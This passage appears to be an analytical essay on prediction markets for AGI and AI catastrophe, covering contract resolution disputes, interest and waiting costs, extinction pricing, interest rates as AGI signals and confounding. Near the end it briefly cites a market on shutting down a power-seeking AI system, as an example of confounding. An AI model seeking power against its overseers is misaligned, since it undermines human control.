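The announcement contracts are harder to settle. Brockman gave a personal opinion, and Business Standard notes that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. But he was speaking for OpenAI at its own event, so a trader holding "Yes" could argue that the company had announced AGI. The explicit wording of Kalshi's any-company contract favours "No", while the shorter rules of its OpenAI contract leave more room for argument. Four days after the launch, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived*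 (2026) still treated whether OpenAI would announce AGI as an open bet.

Huang's statement shouldn't count under the any-company rules either, because he was praising another company's model. He had made a similar claim in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman had defined AGI as a system that could build a company worth over $1 billion (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). Huang pointed out that the company wouldn't have to last.

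An expert panel could have decided either way, depending on who sat on it. Huang sells the chips OpenAI uses, which gives him a financial interest in the answer. A Manifold creator could also have decided either way, although the creator judging Metaculus' test has to wait for Metaculus to settle its own question.

OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were once due to end when OpenAI reached AGI, which the companies' contract reportedly tied to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. The companies removed this condition from the payment terms in April 2026, as Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* recounts. If it had still applied in September, Brockman's remark could have saved OpenAI a great deal of money, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to dispute it.

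### When exchanges change or dispute the rules

Exchanges sometimes add to the rules after people have bet. Almost $3 million was traded on a Polymarket contract on when Anthropic would release its Claude Mythos model. In June 2026, Anthropic released a related model called Fable, and Polymarket then added that any model Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class" would count. Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull’arrivo di Claude Mythos* reports that this infuriated traders who had bet on other dates, since Fable was much more limited than the model they had expected. Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* reports that a student lost $35,000 the same month when Polymarket clarified that news of a bitcoin sale had come out too late to count.

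Two exchanges can also settle the same question differently, even when its terms are much easier to define than AGI. After the rapper Cardi B danced in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, traders argued about whether she had "performed". indy100's *Why Cardi B's brief Super Bowl cameo caused chaos in betting markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi settled at the last traded price and eventually returned everyone's money, while Polymarket initially settled on "Yes".

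In a conditional contract, the ruling on whether AGI has arrived determines whether the bet counts or is refunded. Suppose a trader paid 10 cents for a contract on catastrophe given AGI, and it is worth 4 cents when the deadline for AGI arrives. A ruling that nobody has built AGI would refund her 10 cents, so she would have a reason to argue for that ruling whether or not she thought the AI systems were AGI.

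### The ageing contract

Manifold's "Aging cured by 2040 if AGI by 2030?" is worded as a conditional, but it pays out only if both events happen. The full rules require AGI by 31 December 2030 and widely available treatments that halt or reverse ageing by 31 December 2040.

If AGI by 2030 has a 50% chance, the 19% price implies a 38% chance of a cure given AGI. The implied chance falls to 24% if AGI has an 80% chance, and rises to 76% if AGI has a 25% chance. Someone who trusted the title and thought a cure had a 19% chance given AGI would consider the price fair, but with a 50% chance of AGI she would be paying twice the 9.5% that the contract is worth to her.

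Changing one sentence would fix this. The market should be void if AGI doesn't arrive by the deadline, and resolve "No" only if AGI arrives without a cure.

The AGI clause would still be weak because it requires a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, but accepts "credible reports" from leading AI organisations or authoritative publications as confirmation. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) turned Brockman's tentative remarks into a flat claim in its headline. A market creator who went by headlines might have accepted that AGI had arrived, while one who read the definition closely would probably have waited.

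### Two standards for writing a contract

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, which proposes using AI forecasts to trigger regulation, lists five things that a conditional forecast must specify. His example is a biological disaster after OpenAI releases a future model:

| Component | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
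| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Scope | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| Role of the AI | Access to GPT-7 is a "but-for or substantial contributing factor" |

This is far more precise than "Doom if AGI by 2040?", but it still has gaps. Abaluck gives three examples of safeguards: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, checking the identity of customers with high-risk biology questions, and restricting access by tier. If OpenAI adopted only one of them, traders could disagree about whether the condition held. The deadline is also fixed, so a release in January 2028 would leave 17 months for a disaster, while a release at the end of May would leave 12.

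In Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, the economists Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh give four tests for a good contract. People must be able to check the outcome objectively. The data behind it must stay available and keep the same definition. The outcome must be too large for a trader to manipulate, and enough people must care about it to trade. Official US employment figures for a large occupation pass the first three tests, and the economists think the lack of interest in trading them can be fixed.

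Contracts on whether a company announces AGI do badly by this standard, because the economists reject data that depend on a single company's voluntary disclosure, and OpenAI can decide for itself whether and when to announce AGI. Benchmarks are better, and the economists suggest contracts on ARC-AGI-3, but the rules would have to name the exact setup. Astra scored 99.9% with one setup and 62.7% with another, so a contract on a score above 90% would have paid out only for the first.

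### "Caused by AI"

The clause about causation is the hardest to settle. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh give the example of a contract on whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double by 2030. Even with the sales figures, which anyone can look up, there is no way to observe what sales would have been without AI. Job losses pose the same difficulty, since a company might blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway.

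Abaluck's wording accepts either of two legal standards. GPT-7 must be a "but-for" cause, meaning the disaster would not have happened without it, or a substantial contributing factor. If the attackers used GPT-7 to plan their attack but could have got the same help from a rival model, GPT-7 would fail the but-for test but might still be a substantial contributing factor. How much help counts as substantial would be a matter of judgement.

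The evidence might also be missing or come too late. Investigators would need to identify the attackers and obtain their conversations with the model, perhaps from a company facing enormous legal claims. Scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19 years after the pandemic began. A similar delay would leave a contract that closes in June 2029 without an answer about an attack that May.

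The drafter could remove the causal clause and count any biological incident that kills a million people. That contract would be much easier to settle, but it would also pay out for a natural pandemic. To show how much extra risk they associated with the release of GPT-7, traders would have to price the same outcome without the release as well. The employment contracts that Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh recommend are likewise easier to settle because they omit the cause. They would show how many jobs people expect an occupation to have, but not how much of any change was due to AI.

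## What does waiting on an uncertain condition do to the price?

A trader who bets on a refundable contract gives up the use of the money until the market pays out or cancels the bet. If the condition fails, she gets her stake back without interest and earns nothing, even if she was right about the risk. When the condition is distant and uncertain, correcting a wrong price may not be worth the wait, especially if the price is too high.

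### The same error from two sides

Suppose a condition has a 25% chance of being met, and the exchange holds all stakes for five years either way. A trader who believes the outcome has a 20% chance if the condition is met buys "Yes" at 10 cents. Her expected gain is 10 cents if the condition is met and nothing if it isn't, or 2.5 cents on average. That is 25% of her stake over five years, or about 4.6% a year.

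In a second market with the same condition, a trader believes the chance is 10% when the price is $0.20. The error is the same size, and his expected gain is also $0.025. But he has to buy "No" at $0.80, so he expects to earn only about 3% over five years, or 0.6% a year.

The second trader would earn much more from government debt. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, describes the interest that the big exchanges pay as similar to the return on US Treasury bills, which suggests a safe return of about 3.5% to 4% a year. At 4%, his 80 cents would earn 17 cents in five years, about seven times what he expects from his bet. The first trader's 10 cents would earn 2.2 cents. She expects only a fraction of a cent more than that from her bet, and she has a 20% chance of losing her whole stake.

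The price therefore has to be very wrong before anyone gains by correcting it. Write *a* for the chance that the condition is met, *c* for the chance of the outcome if it is, *p* for the price, and *g* for what a dollar earns in the bond over the whole period, here about $0.217. Buying "Yes" beats the bond if *a* × (*c* − *p*) is greater than *g* × *p*. Buying "No" beats it if *a* × (*p* − *c*) is greater than *g* × (1 − *p*). If every trader believes that *c* is 10%, cares only about average gains and holds the contract for all five years, the limits are:

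| Chance that the condition is met | "Yes" beats the bond if the price is below | "No" beats the bond if the price is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 cents | 26 cents |
| 50% | 7 cents | 37 cents |
| 25% | 5 cents | 52 cents |
| 10% | 3 cents | 72 cents |

Between the two limits, nobody has a financial reason to trade, so the price can stay wherever an early or careless trader left it. If the condition has a 25% chance of being met, the price could stay at 40 cents even if everyone agreed it should be 10. Even a trader who was certain the outcome would not happen would need a price above 46 cents for buying "No" to return more than the bond.

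The range extends much further above 10 cents than below it because "No" costs more than "Yes" when an outcome is unlikely. Maresca credits this explanation to Antweiler (2012), who showed that this difference in cost pushes prices in long-term markets towards 50%, so unlikely outcomes are overpriced and likely ones underpriced.

### Waiting for AGI, then for its consequences

An AGI contract usually involves two waits. The earlier example was a contract on an AI catastrophe by 2040 that is void if nobody has built AGI by the end of 2030. A trader who buys "No" at 80 cents in late 2026 waits about four years to find out whether the bet counts. If nobody builds AGI, she gets her 80 cents back but has missed about 14 cents of interest at 4%. If somebody does, she may have to wait another ten years, because "No" can't win until the end of 2040. If it wins, she collects $1, but a 4% bond would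 have turned her 80 cents into about $1.39.

A trader who buys "No" can therefore be right about everything and still earn less than she would from the bond. Even if she were certain that AGI would arrive by 2030 and that no catastrophe would follow, she should pay at most 58 cents for "No". The price of a catastrophe could therefore stay at 42% and even she would have no reason to bet against it. "Yes" can pay out sooner, because a catastrophe would settle the contract immediately, though the winnings might then be worth very little.

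Traders don't have to hold their contracts to the end. If AGI arrived in 2029 and seemed safe, the price of "No" would probably rise and its holders could sell. But buyers would pay less because they would still face an 11-year wait. The arrival of AGI would also remove the risk of a refund, which gives traders a reason to put off their research until then, so the price might become more accurate only after the decision to build AGI.

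Metaculus forecasters lose no interest by waiting, but they get their scores later. Metaculus has scheduled 1 January 2036 as the resolution date for two questions by will_aldred, one on extinction five years after AGI and the other *Five years after AGI, how happy will people be?* (2024). The median Metaculus forecast for general AI is 8 November 2030, which would put the five-year mark less than eight weeks before the scheduled resolution.

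If the series uses that definition, AGI has a roughly even chance of coming too late for the schedule. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive after October 2036, when the questions should already have closed. The schedule leaves much more time for weakly general AI, whose median date of September 2027 would put the five-year mark in 2032. Metaculus' introduction to the series doesn't define AGI or give a rule for what happens if AGI comes late.

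If Metaculus cancelled the questions in 2036, it would score forecasts only if AGI had arrived by the start of 2031. Forecasters would do best by predicting for that case, which probably involves unusually fast progress, and ignoring what might follow if AGI arrived in 2045. If Metaculus postponed the date instead, the forecasts would also cover later arrivals of AGI, but some forecasters would wait decades for a score.

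### Are long-dated prices biased?

Ordinary contracts, which have no condition that could fail, already show the expected bias. The best-known study, Page and Clemen (2013), analysed more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Prices were fairly accurate close to the event, but for distant events, traders paid too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones. Maresca puts the bias they found at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found the same pattern at long horizons in every subject area it examined on Kalshi, and on Polymarket in the three areas where it could compare the two exchanges.

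This doesn't prove that the cost of waiting causes the bias, because people also know less about distant events. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by looking at Polymarket contracts where hardly any doubt seemed to remain. In one, on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, "No" traded at around 96 cents for months. It is more plausible that traders wanted a return of about 4% for tying up their money for most of a year than that they saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

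Gebele and Matthes selected markets where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven days in a row and the price had not sharply reversed afterwards. They took the highest prices at each distance from settlement and treated the gap below $1 as the cost of waiting. Near-certain contracts were cheaper the further they were from settlement, and adjusting for this cost removed between 48% and 88% of that pattern. The estimated cost is probably too high because some of these contracts must still have carried a little real doubt, which, as Gebele and Matthes acknowledge, the method counts as a cost of waiting.

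A condition would have distorted the price of the Jesus contract even more. Suppose the bet had counted only if some other event with a 25% chance happened. A trader would then have had to buy "No" at about 86 cents to earn the same expected return over the same wait. The contract could therefore have implied a 14% chance of the Second Coming even if every trader considered it impossible. A price of 14% for a catastrophe given AGI could be equally uninformative about traders' beliefs.

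Maresca's own simulated markets suggest that waiting biases prices less than an extension of Antweiler's model predicts. The traders were large language models, half with a high tolerance for risk and half with a medium one. Some markets settled in four days and others in two years. The traders had the same information in both, and Maresca knew the true probabilities, so a lack of knowledge about distant events could not explain any difference. The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points of bias, whereas the extended model predicted about 6.

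The effect may have been small partly because the traders were language models, which other researchers have found trade more like the rational investors in textbooks than people do. Two years is also short compared with the wait for many AGI contracts. But the effect on participation was large. The traders put 75% of their wealth into the short markets and only 17% into the long ones, which is a bad sign for AGI markets that already have very few traders.

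### Interest on stakes

Exchanges can compensate traders for the wait by paying interest. Kalshi began doing so on 10 October 2024, at 4.05% a year on cash and open positions. By November 2026 the rate was 3.50%, and Kalshi can change it at any time. Only US users with an average monthly balance of at least $250 qualify.

Polymarket was paying 4.00% annual interest in March 2026, also at a variable rate, but only in certain markets. The scheme started with political and geopolitical contracts, such as those on the 2028 US presidential election and the leadership of Russia and China, according to blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions*. Holders of a new conditional contract on AGI would earn this interest only if Polymarket added the contract to the scheme.

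In Maresca's simulation, paying interest removed about 83% of the accuracy loss caused by the longer wait. It also raised the share of wealth in the long markets from 17% to 62%. There is little evidence from real markets yet, because the exchanges introduced interest so recently that few multi-year markets have both paid it and settled.

Both exchanges calculate interest on what a position is currently worth. Maresca gives the example of a trader who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price fall to 25 cents. She then earns interest on $250, although she put in $500. This would be a particular problem for a refundable contract, because if the condition failed, she would get the full $500 back but would have earned interest on only half of it since the fall.

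Even full interest at the safe rate would solve only part of the problem. The trader who bought "No" at 80 cents when he thought the right price was 90 would no longer lose money compared with a bond, but his expected reward for correcting the price would still be only 0.6% a year. On a $1,000 bet, he would expect to earn about $31 above interest over five years, compared with $125 if the condition were certain to hold. The $94 difference comes from the three-in-four chance that the exchange will cancel the bet, not from the wait.

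Thirty-one dollars doesn't pay for much research into AI risk. The trader could bet more, but in a thin market his own trades would soon move the price and use up the profit. Interest might therefore attract people who already have an opinion but give them little reason to improve it.

### Void now, settle again in 2060

A Manifold user tried to avoid the wait. In the user's market, *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060*, traders bet on what would have contributed to humanity's survival. The market was open for only a short time and attracted 56 traders and about Ṁ12,000 in volume. The creator then voided every answer, which returned everyone's play money. If humanity survives until 2060, the creator or another moderator will restore the bets as they stood when trading closed. Experts will then grade each answer from 0% to 100%, and the market will pay out on those grades.

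Traders could use their money elsewhere almost immediately, so they lost nearly nothing by waiting. But they also had little reason to be accurate. The immediate rewards were bonuses for submitting answers that attracted traders, bragging rights and perhaps a bounty for an insightful comment. The creator hoped the market would work like a poll weighted by how much people were willing to spend, but being willing to spend money they expect back within days is a weak sign of conviction.

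One trader complained that the format had no consequences for bad opinions. He preferred an older market on the same subject that stayed open. It might never settle either, but its price would move as AI developed, so people could make or lose money in the meantime. That is an advantage of an open market, although its traders may be predicting one another's opinions instead of the outcome.

Another trader asked why Manifold's loans wouldn't solve the problem, since he calculated that they would return about 91% of the stakes within two months. Someone replied that a cap on leverage now prevented this. A market can also settle early, using a later forecast instead of the outcome. Similarly, Manifold's *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers* will settle on what researchers believe once AGI exists, without waiting to see whether they are right.

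The creator of the 2060 market later called it a weird experiment and wasn't sure it had produced much insight. Running it with real money would be even harder, because an exchange holds stakes so that losers can't refuse to pay. If it returned the stakes now, it would have to collect the losses from people decades later.

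## Can a market price an outcome that makes its winnings worthless?

A trader who is certain that AGI will kill everyone has no reason to bet on it. If she buys "Yes" in an extinction market at 5 cents and is right, she won't be alive to collect the $1. Someone who puts the risk at 50% still gains by selling "Yes" at that price, because he keeps the 5 cents in every future where he can spend it. If traders cared only about what they could collect, the price would be close to zero whatever they believed.

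Any outcome that changes how much people need money, or what it can buy, will distort the price of a contract on that outcome, with extinction as the extreme case.

### How the value of money enters the price

To leave out the cost of waiting, imagine that traders pay each other only at the end, once they know what AGI has led to. Let *P* be the chance they give a catastrophe if AGI arrives, and *q* the price of a contract that pays $1 if there is one. An extra dollar is worth *m1* to them after a catastrophe and *m2* without one. A buyer gains 1 − *q* dollars if there is a catastrophe and loses *q* dollars if there isn't. Counting what those dollars are worth to her, she breaks even when

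*P* × *m1* × (1 − *q*) = (1 − *P*) × *m2* × *q*

Solving for *q* gives the price:

*q* = *P* × *m1* / (*P* × *m1* + (1 − *P*) × *m2*)

If a dollar is worth the same whether or not the catastrophe happens, the price *q* equals the probability *P*. But suppose traders put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and think a dollar would be worth a tenth as much afterwards, perhaps because there would be little left to buy. The price is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or 2.4%. As *m1*, the value of a dollar after a catastrophe, falls to zero, so does the price.

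Great abundance after AGI has the opposite effect and raises the price of "Yes", because traders value a payout more after a catastrophe than when they already have plenty. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, if incomes would rise tenfold without a catastrophe and stay at today's level after one, the same 20% belief would produce a price of 71%.

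| If traders believe the chance is 20% and | a dollar after a catastrophe is worth | the price is |
|---|---|---|
| nobody survives a catastrophe | nothing | 0% |
| survivors find little to buy | a tenth as much as without one | 2.4% |
| a catastrophe doesn't affect the value of money | the same | 20% |
| a catastrophe halves incomes | twice as much | 33% |
| incomes rise tenfold unless there is a catastrophe | ten times as much | 71% |

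The formula is hard to use to infer traders' beliefs from a price because nobody can observe *m1* and *m2*. A price of 2.4% could come from traders who believe the chance of catastrophe is 2.4%, who believe it is 20% and discount post-catastrophe dollars by a factor of 10, or who believe it is 71% and discount them by a factor of 100.

Contracts on other outcomes have a related problem. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows that when two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on futures where money still has value. Suppose traders expect a 30% chance that AGI causes extinction, a 20% chance that it causes mass unemployment, and a 50% chance that it causes neither. If stakes are settled at the end, a contract on mass unemployment would trade at about 29%, which is 20% divided by the 70% chance of survival. This price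 is the probability of mass unemployment given survival, even if the contract's rules don't mention survival.

*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Karnofsky, who suspects that AI will transform the economy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the economy becomes dramatically richer or poorer by the end of 2044. The money would be worth far more to him in a poor future than in a rich one. The odds he should accept therefore depend on which he thinks is more likely, and readers can't infer that from the bet.

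### Paying the pessimist in advance

A person who expects the world to end can still use money today. In 2017, Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms. Caplan wins if biological humans are still walking around on the Earth's surface. He also wins if somebody who controls an AGI deliberately uses it to end the world, but not if somebody simply builds one and turns it loose. If either man dies before the bet is settled, his heirs take his place. Yudkowsky also asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky would strongly prefer the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's amazing record of winning bets.

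Caplan regards this as mainly a bet that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, will stay below 5.5%, since $100 invested at that rate would double in 13 years. For Yudkowsky, the bet was much like a loan. If he had borrowed $100 at 6% for 13 years instead, he would have had to repay $213, or about $165 in 2017 money if inflation averaged 2%. If he could get such a loan, it would have been a better deal than the bet, however likely he thought doom was.

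*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a newer bet with steeper terms. Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe him $500 plus inflation if the world survives to the same date. If three and a half years remained, a government bond paying 2.6% above inflation would have turned $250 into about $274 after inflation. On average, Caplan therefore does better than the bond if the chance of doom is below about 45%, and Colburn gains only if it is higher. The bet is evidence that they disagree, although both men may also value the publicity.

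Bettors could make this kind of bet conditional on AGI. The optimist might pay $100 now and get it back with interest if nobody builds AGI by the deadline. If somebody does and people survive, he would get $125 with interest. He would expect to break even if he put the risk of extinction given AGI at 20%, because an 80% chance of $125 is worth $100.

These private bets would be hard to turn into a market. The pessimist has to be free to spend the money, so an exchange couldn't hold it as collateral. Without collateral, the exchange would be making long-term personal loans to people who don't expect to repay them.

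Caplan argues that people who took their own pessimism seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing this. This is a fair challenge to someone nearly certain of doom by 2030, but it is much weaker against someone who puts the risk at 20%, since that person has an 80% chance of having to repay the debt.

### Interest rates as a forecast of AGI

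The bond market is a much larger version of the same bet. As *Betting on bad futures* points out, people who expect the world to end soon can borrow from people who don't. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AGI soon, real interest rates would be high because less money would be available to lend. People who expect to die have no reason to save, and people who expect to become rich would prefer to spend more now.

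Chow and colleagues base their argument on a standard equation, *r* = *ρ* + *σg*. *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is economic growth, *σ* measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time, and *ρ* measures how much they discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% a year implies an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. At the end of 2022, the US real rate was only 1.6% at both 10- and 30-year maturities. They concluded that investors were decisively rejecting the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years.

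"Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates" found that higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. There is almost no such evidence for extinction risk, so it relies on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

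The effect on interest rates is much smaller when AGI is uncertain. Suppose the ten-year rate would normally be 3%, but investors see a 20% chance that within ten years everyone will be either dead or too rich to care about money. A bond is worth nothing to them in those futures, so its price falls by 20% and the rate rises to about 5.3%. Even infinite growth in the rich futures wouldn't raise the rate further.

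Real rates have risen. *US-Anleihen* (2026) gives the ten-year real rate as 2.78% on 23 November 2026. If the whole increase since 2022 came from investors who thought money might become worthless, it would imply about an 11% chance of that happening within ten years. But there are more ordinary explanations. *Costliest U.S. bond sale since 2001 is investor warning to Bessent* (Ritchie, 2026) attributes high long-term rates to the growing US deficit. The ten-year real rate also reached 4.41% in January 2000, when hardly anyone expected AGI soon.

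Interest rates might also stay low even if well-informed investors expected AGI. An investor who foresaw it could bet that rates would rise, but she would profit only if many other people came to expect AGI too while money was still useful. She could instead spend her savings, but that would have no visible effect on a market this large. Rates may therefore reflect the expectations of millions of ordinary savers more than those of the best-informed traders. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' discussion of stock prices wrote that nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

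Some economists question whether AGI would raise interest rates at all. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Decker, 2025) points out that growth also brings better products. If a future dollar could buy things that don't exist today, people might want to save more, which could lower rates. Money could also matter more after AGI if it determined who controlled the AI systems. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this case and predicts higher rates before AGI arrives. According to Blockworks, that model produced rates of up to 16%, but in a second paper by Maresca the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, because workers rush to save before their labour loses its value.

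Bond prices seem to react to AI news, but in the opposite direction to what Chow, Halperin and Mazlish would predict if the news made AGI seem closer. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released AI models. Long-term US interest rates fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. The result is stronger over 15 trading days on each side of a release than over 30. Over 30 days, it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of bonds tested.

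Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, in the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. But Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt that investors were becoming more pessimistic about growth. If AI improves the government's finances, government bonds become safer and investors accept lower interest. Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that rates instead rose around the release of models that anyone can download.

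Even if economists settled these disputes, an interest rate couldn't replace a conditional contract on catastrophe, because it would respond the same way to a 10% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of unlimited wealth. Stock prices don't separate the two cleanly either. Chow and colleagues note that fear of extinction should lower stock prices, while hope of rapid growth could raise or lower them, because growth would increase future profits but higher interest rates would reduce their present value.

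### Betting on disasters that people survive

Traders could instead bet on smaller disasters, such as an AI system killing 10,000 or a million people, and use the prices to estimate the risk of larger ones. Among wars and epidemics, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by roughly the same factor. If a disaster that killed a million people had a 10% chance, and each tenfold increase in deaths halved the probability, one that killed a billion would have a chance of about 1.3%.

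Manifold has a set of markets like this on AI disasters before 2029. At one point, they put the chance of at least 10,000 deaths at 56% and the chance of at least 1,000 deaths at 55%, which can't both be right, since any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. More trading could fix that error, but it wouldn't show whether the curve continues all the way to extinction. A pandemic becomes less likely to reach survivors as they become more isolated, but an AI system trying to kill everyone could search for them. Extinction might then be almost as likely as a disaster that killed half of humanity, and traders couldn't tell this from the prices of small disasters.

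The value of money also affects these contracts, usually in the opposite direction. Survivors of a large disaster would probably be poorer, so a payout would be worth more to them and the price would overstate the disaster's probability. The effect is small for a disaster that kills 10,000 people out of eight billion, but larger for one that wrecks the economy. Such a disaster could also bankrupt the exchange before it paid anyone.

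### Extinction markets as opinion polls

Under the formula, "Yes" should be nearly worthless in any extinction market, yet people on Manifold buy it, presumably using play money to express an opinion. The commenter who called Kendiukhov's markets "mana-weighted polls" still found them interesting, but advised readers to interpret the results accordingly. A poll weighted by play money gives the most influence to people with large balances and strong feelings about the question, who may not be the people who know most about AI.

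The prices still carry some information, because the incentives fail only for buyers of "Yes". A trader who thinks the price is too high can buy "No" and collect if humanity survives. In a busy market with a close deadline, a high price would be hard to dismiss, since it would mean that few people were willing to take an easy profit. A low price would show very little. Most extinction markets have long deadlines, which make even a high price weaker evidence because the return on "No" is too small to be worth the wait.

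Changes in the price can be informative too. A sharp drop when governments signed an AI treaty would suggest that traders thought the treaty would help. Traders can also profit from such changes before the world ends. Yudkowsky opened a Manifold market on extinction by 2030 that is due to be void in 2027, but anyone who buys "Yes" before a rise can sell at a profit first. His market once stood at 13%, compared with 5% for a similar market without the early ending. The gap fits the theory that worthless winnings hold the price down, although people who share Yudkowsky's views may also have been more likely to find his market. Since his market will never settle on the real outcome, its traders only have to predict what other traders will think.

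### Forecasts without money

Extinction would make a forecaster's reputation as worthless as her money. Under the squared penalty that many forecasting contests use, someone who believes the risk of extinction is 30% and reports it honestly gets a penalty of 0.09 if people survive. If she reports zero, she gets no penalty if people survive, which is the only case in which she is scored. If she believes the risk is 3%, the penalty for reporting it honestly is only 0.0009, so she has little reason to lie but also little reason to work out whether the right number is 3% or 1%.

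This problem came up in debates over the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on various global risks and superforecasters, who had excellent records on ordinary questions. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the experts put it at 3%. Some readers wondered whether these estimates were low because nobody could win a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

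Astral Codex Ten doubts this. The organisers gave most of the prize money for other things: persuading fellow participants, predicting smaller events on the way to a catastrophe, and guessing what other people would forecast. This last reward, known as reciprocal scoring, can be paid before anyone knows whether humanity will survive. Its weakness is that a participant who expects everyone else to give a low number should also give one. The blog also argues that participants were mostly giving their honest opinions, and that nobody would expect survival until 2100 to prove 0.4% a better forecast than 3%.

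Incentives also can't easily explain why the two groups disagreed, because neither could collect anything after extinction. Large disagreements remain even when most people would live to see the result. Metaculus forecasters gave a 30% chance in the summer of 2022 to a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, while the tournament's superforecasters gave it 9%. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Metaculus may attract people who worry about such risks.

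## Does the price given a policy show what the policy would cause?

Even if every price equalled the true conditional probability, comparing the market's prices for an AI catastrophe with and without a licensing law could mislead a legislator. If legislators tend to pass such laws when AI is dangerous, this confounding will make the law itself look dangerous.

Voters who rely on well-calibrated conditional markets can still be badly misled about which policy or party to choose, because good calibration only means that events priced at 10% happen about 10% of the time. The writer Richard Hanania describes the hope that people could find out which US party is better for economic growth by betting on GDP conditional on each party winning, provided the markets were well calibrated. He has since become less hopeful, partly because so few people bet on such questions.

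### An election and a North Korean leader

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a post on the forum LessWrong, demonstrates this with an invented example. US voters are choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush in 2016, and they want to avoid a North Korean nuclear attack. Rebels may overthrow Kim Jong-un before he can launch one. Everyone knows that the world is in one of seven equally likely states:

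| Kim's fate | Election winner | Number of states | States with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in power | Clinton | 2 | 1 |
| Stays in power | Bush | 2 | 1 |
| Loses power | Clinton | 1 | 0 |
| Loses power | Bush | 2 | 0 |

By assumption, the winner never affects whether there is an attack. Whether somebody forced a Clinton victory or a Bush victory in all seven states, there would be an attack in two of them, a risk of 2/7, or 29%.

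The market prices make Bush look safer. Clinton wins in three of the possible states of the world and there is an attack in one of those, so the price of an attack given a Clinton victory is 33%. Bush wins in four, also with one attack, so the price given a Bush victory is 25%. Voters who relied on these prices would elect Bush to reduce the risk of nuclear war, although their choice doesn't affect it. The confounder is whether Kim stays in power, because Clinton wins half the time if he does and a third of the time if he doesn't. Refunding the bets that were conditional on the losing candidate's victory wouldn't change the prices.

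The post suggests testing methods like this by applying them to a case where the decision has no effect. If a method shows an effect anyway, it is biased.

The outcome can also cause the condition. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight imagines a market that gives a higher probability of rising carbon emissions with a climate treaty than without one. The treaty might cause the increase, or rising emissions might frighten voters into demanding a treaty.

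Dynomight also discusses a real play-money market from 2022. Traders gave an 18% chance that somebody would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and related prices implied a 5.4% chance if it didn't. The blogger thought the difference was probably because a no-fly zone would lead to clashes and escalation. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to take other risks, such as sending in tanks.

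The same problem affects Manifold's market on AI causing the population to fall below 5,000, which stood at 45% if somebody shuts down an AI system for seeking power and 13% if nobody does. A shutdown would be bad news mainly because it would show that power-seeking systems exist, so the higher figure is no reason to leave such systems running.

### A licensing law that looks dangerous

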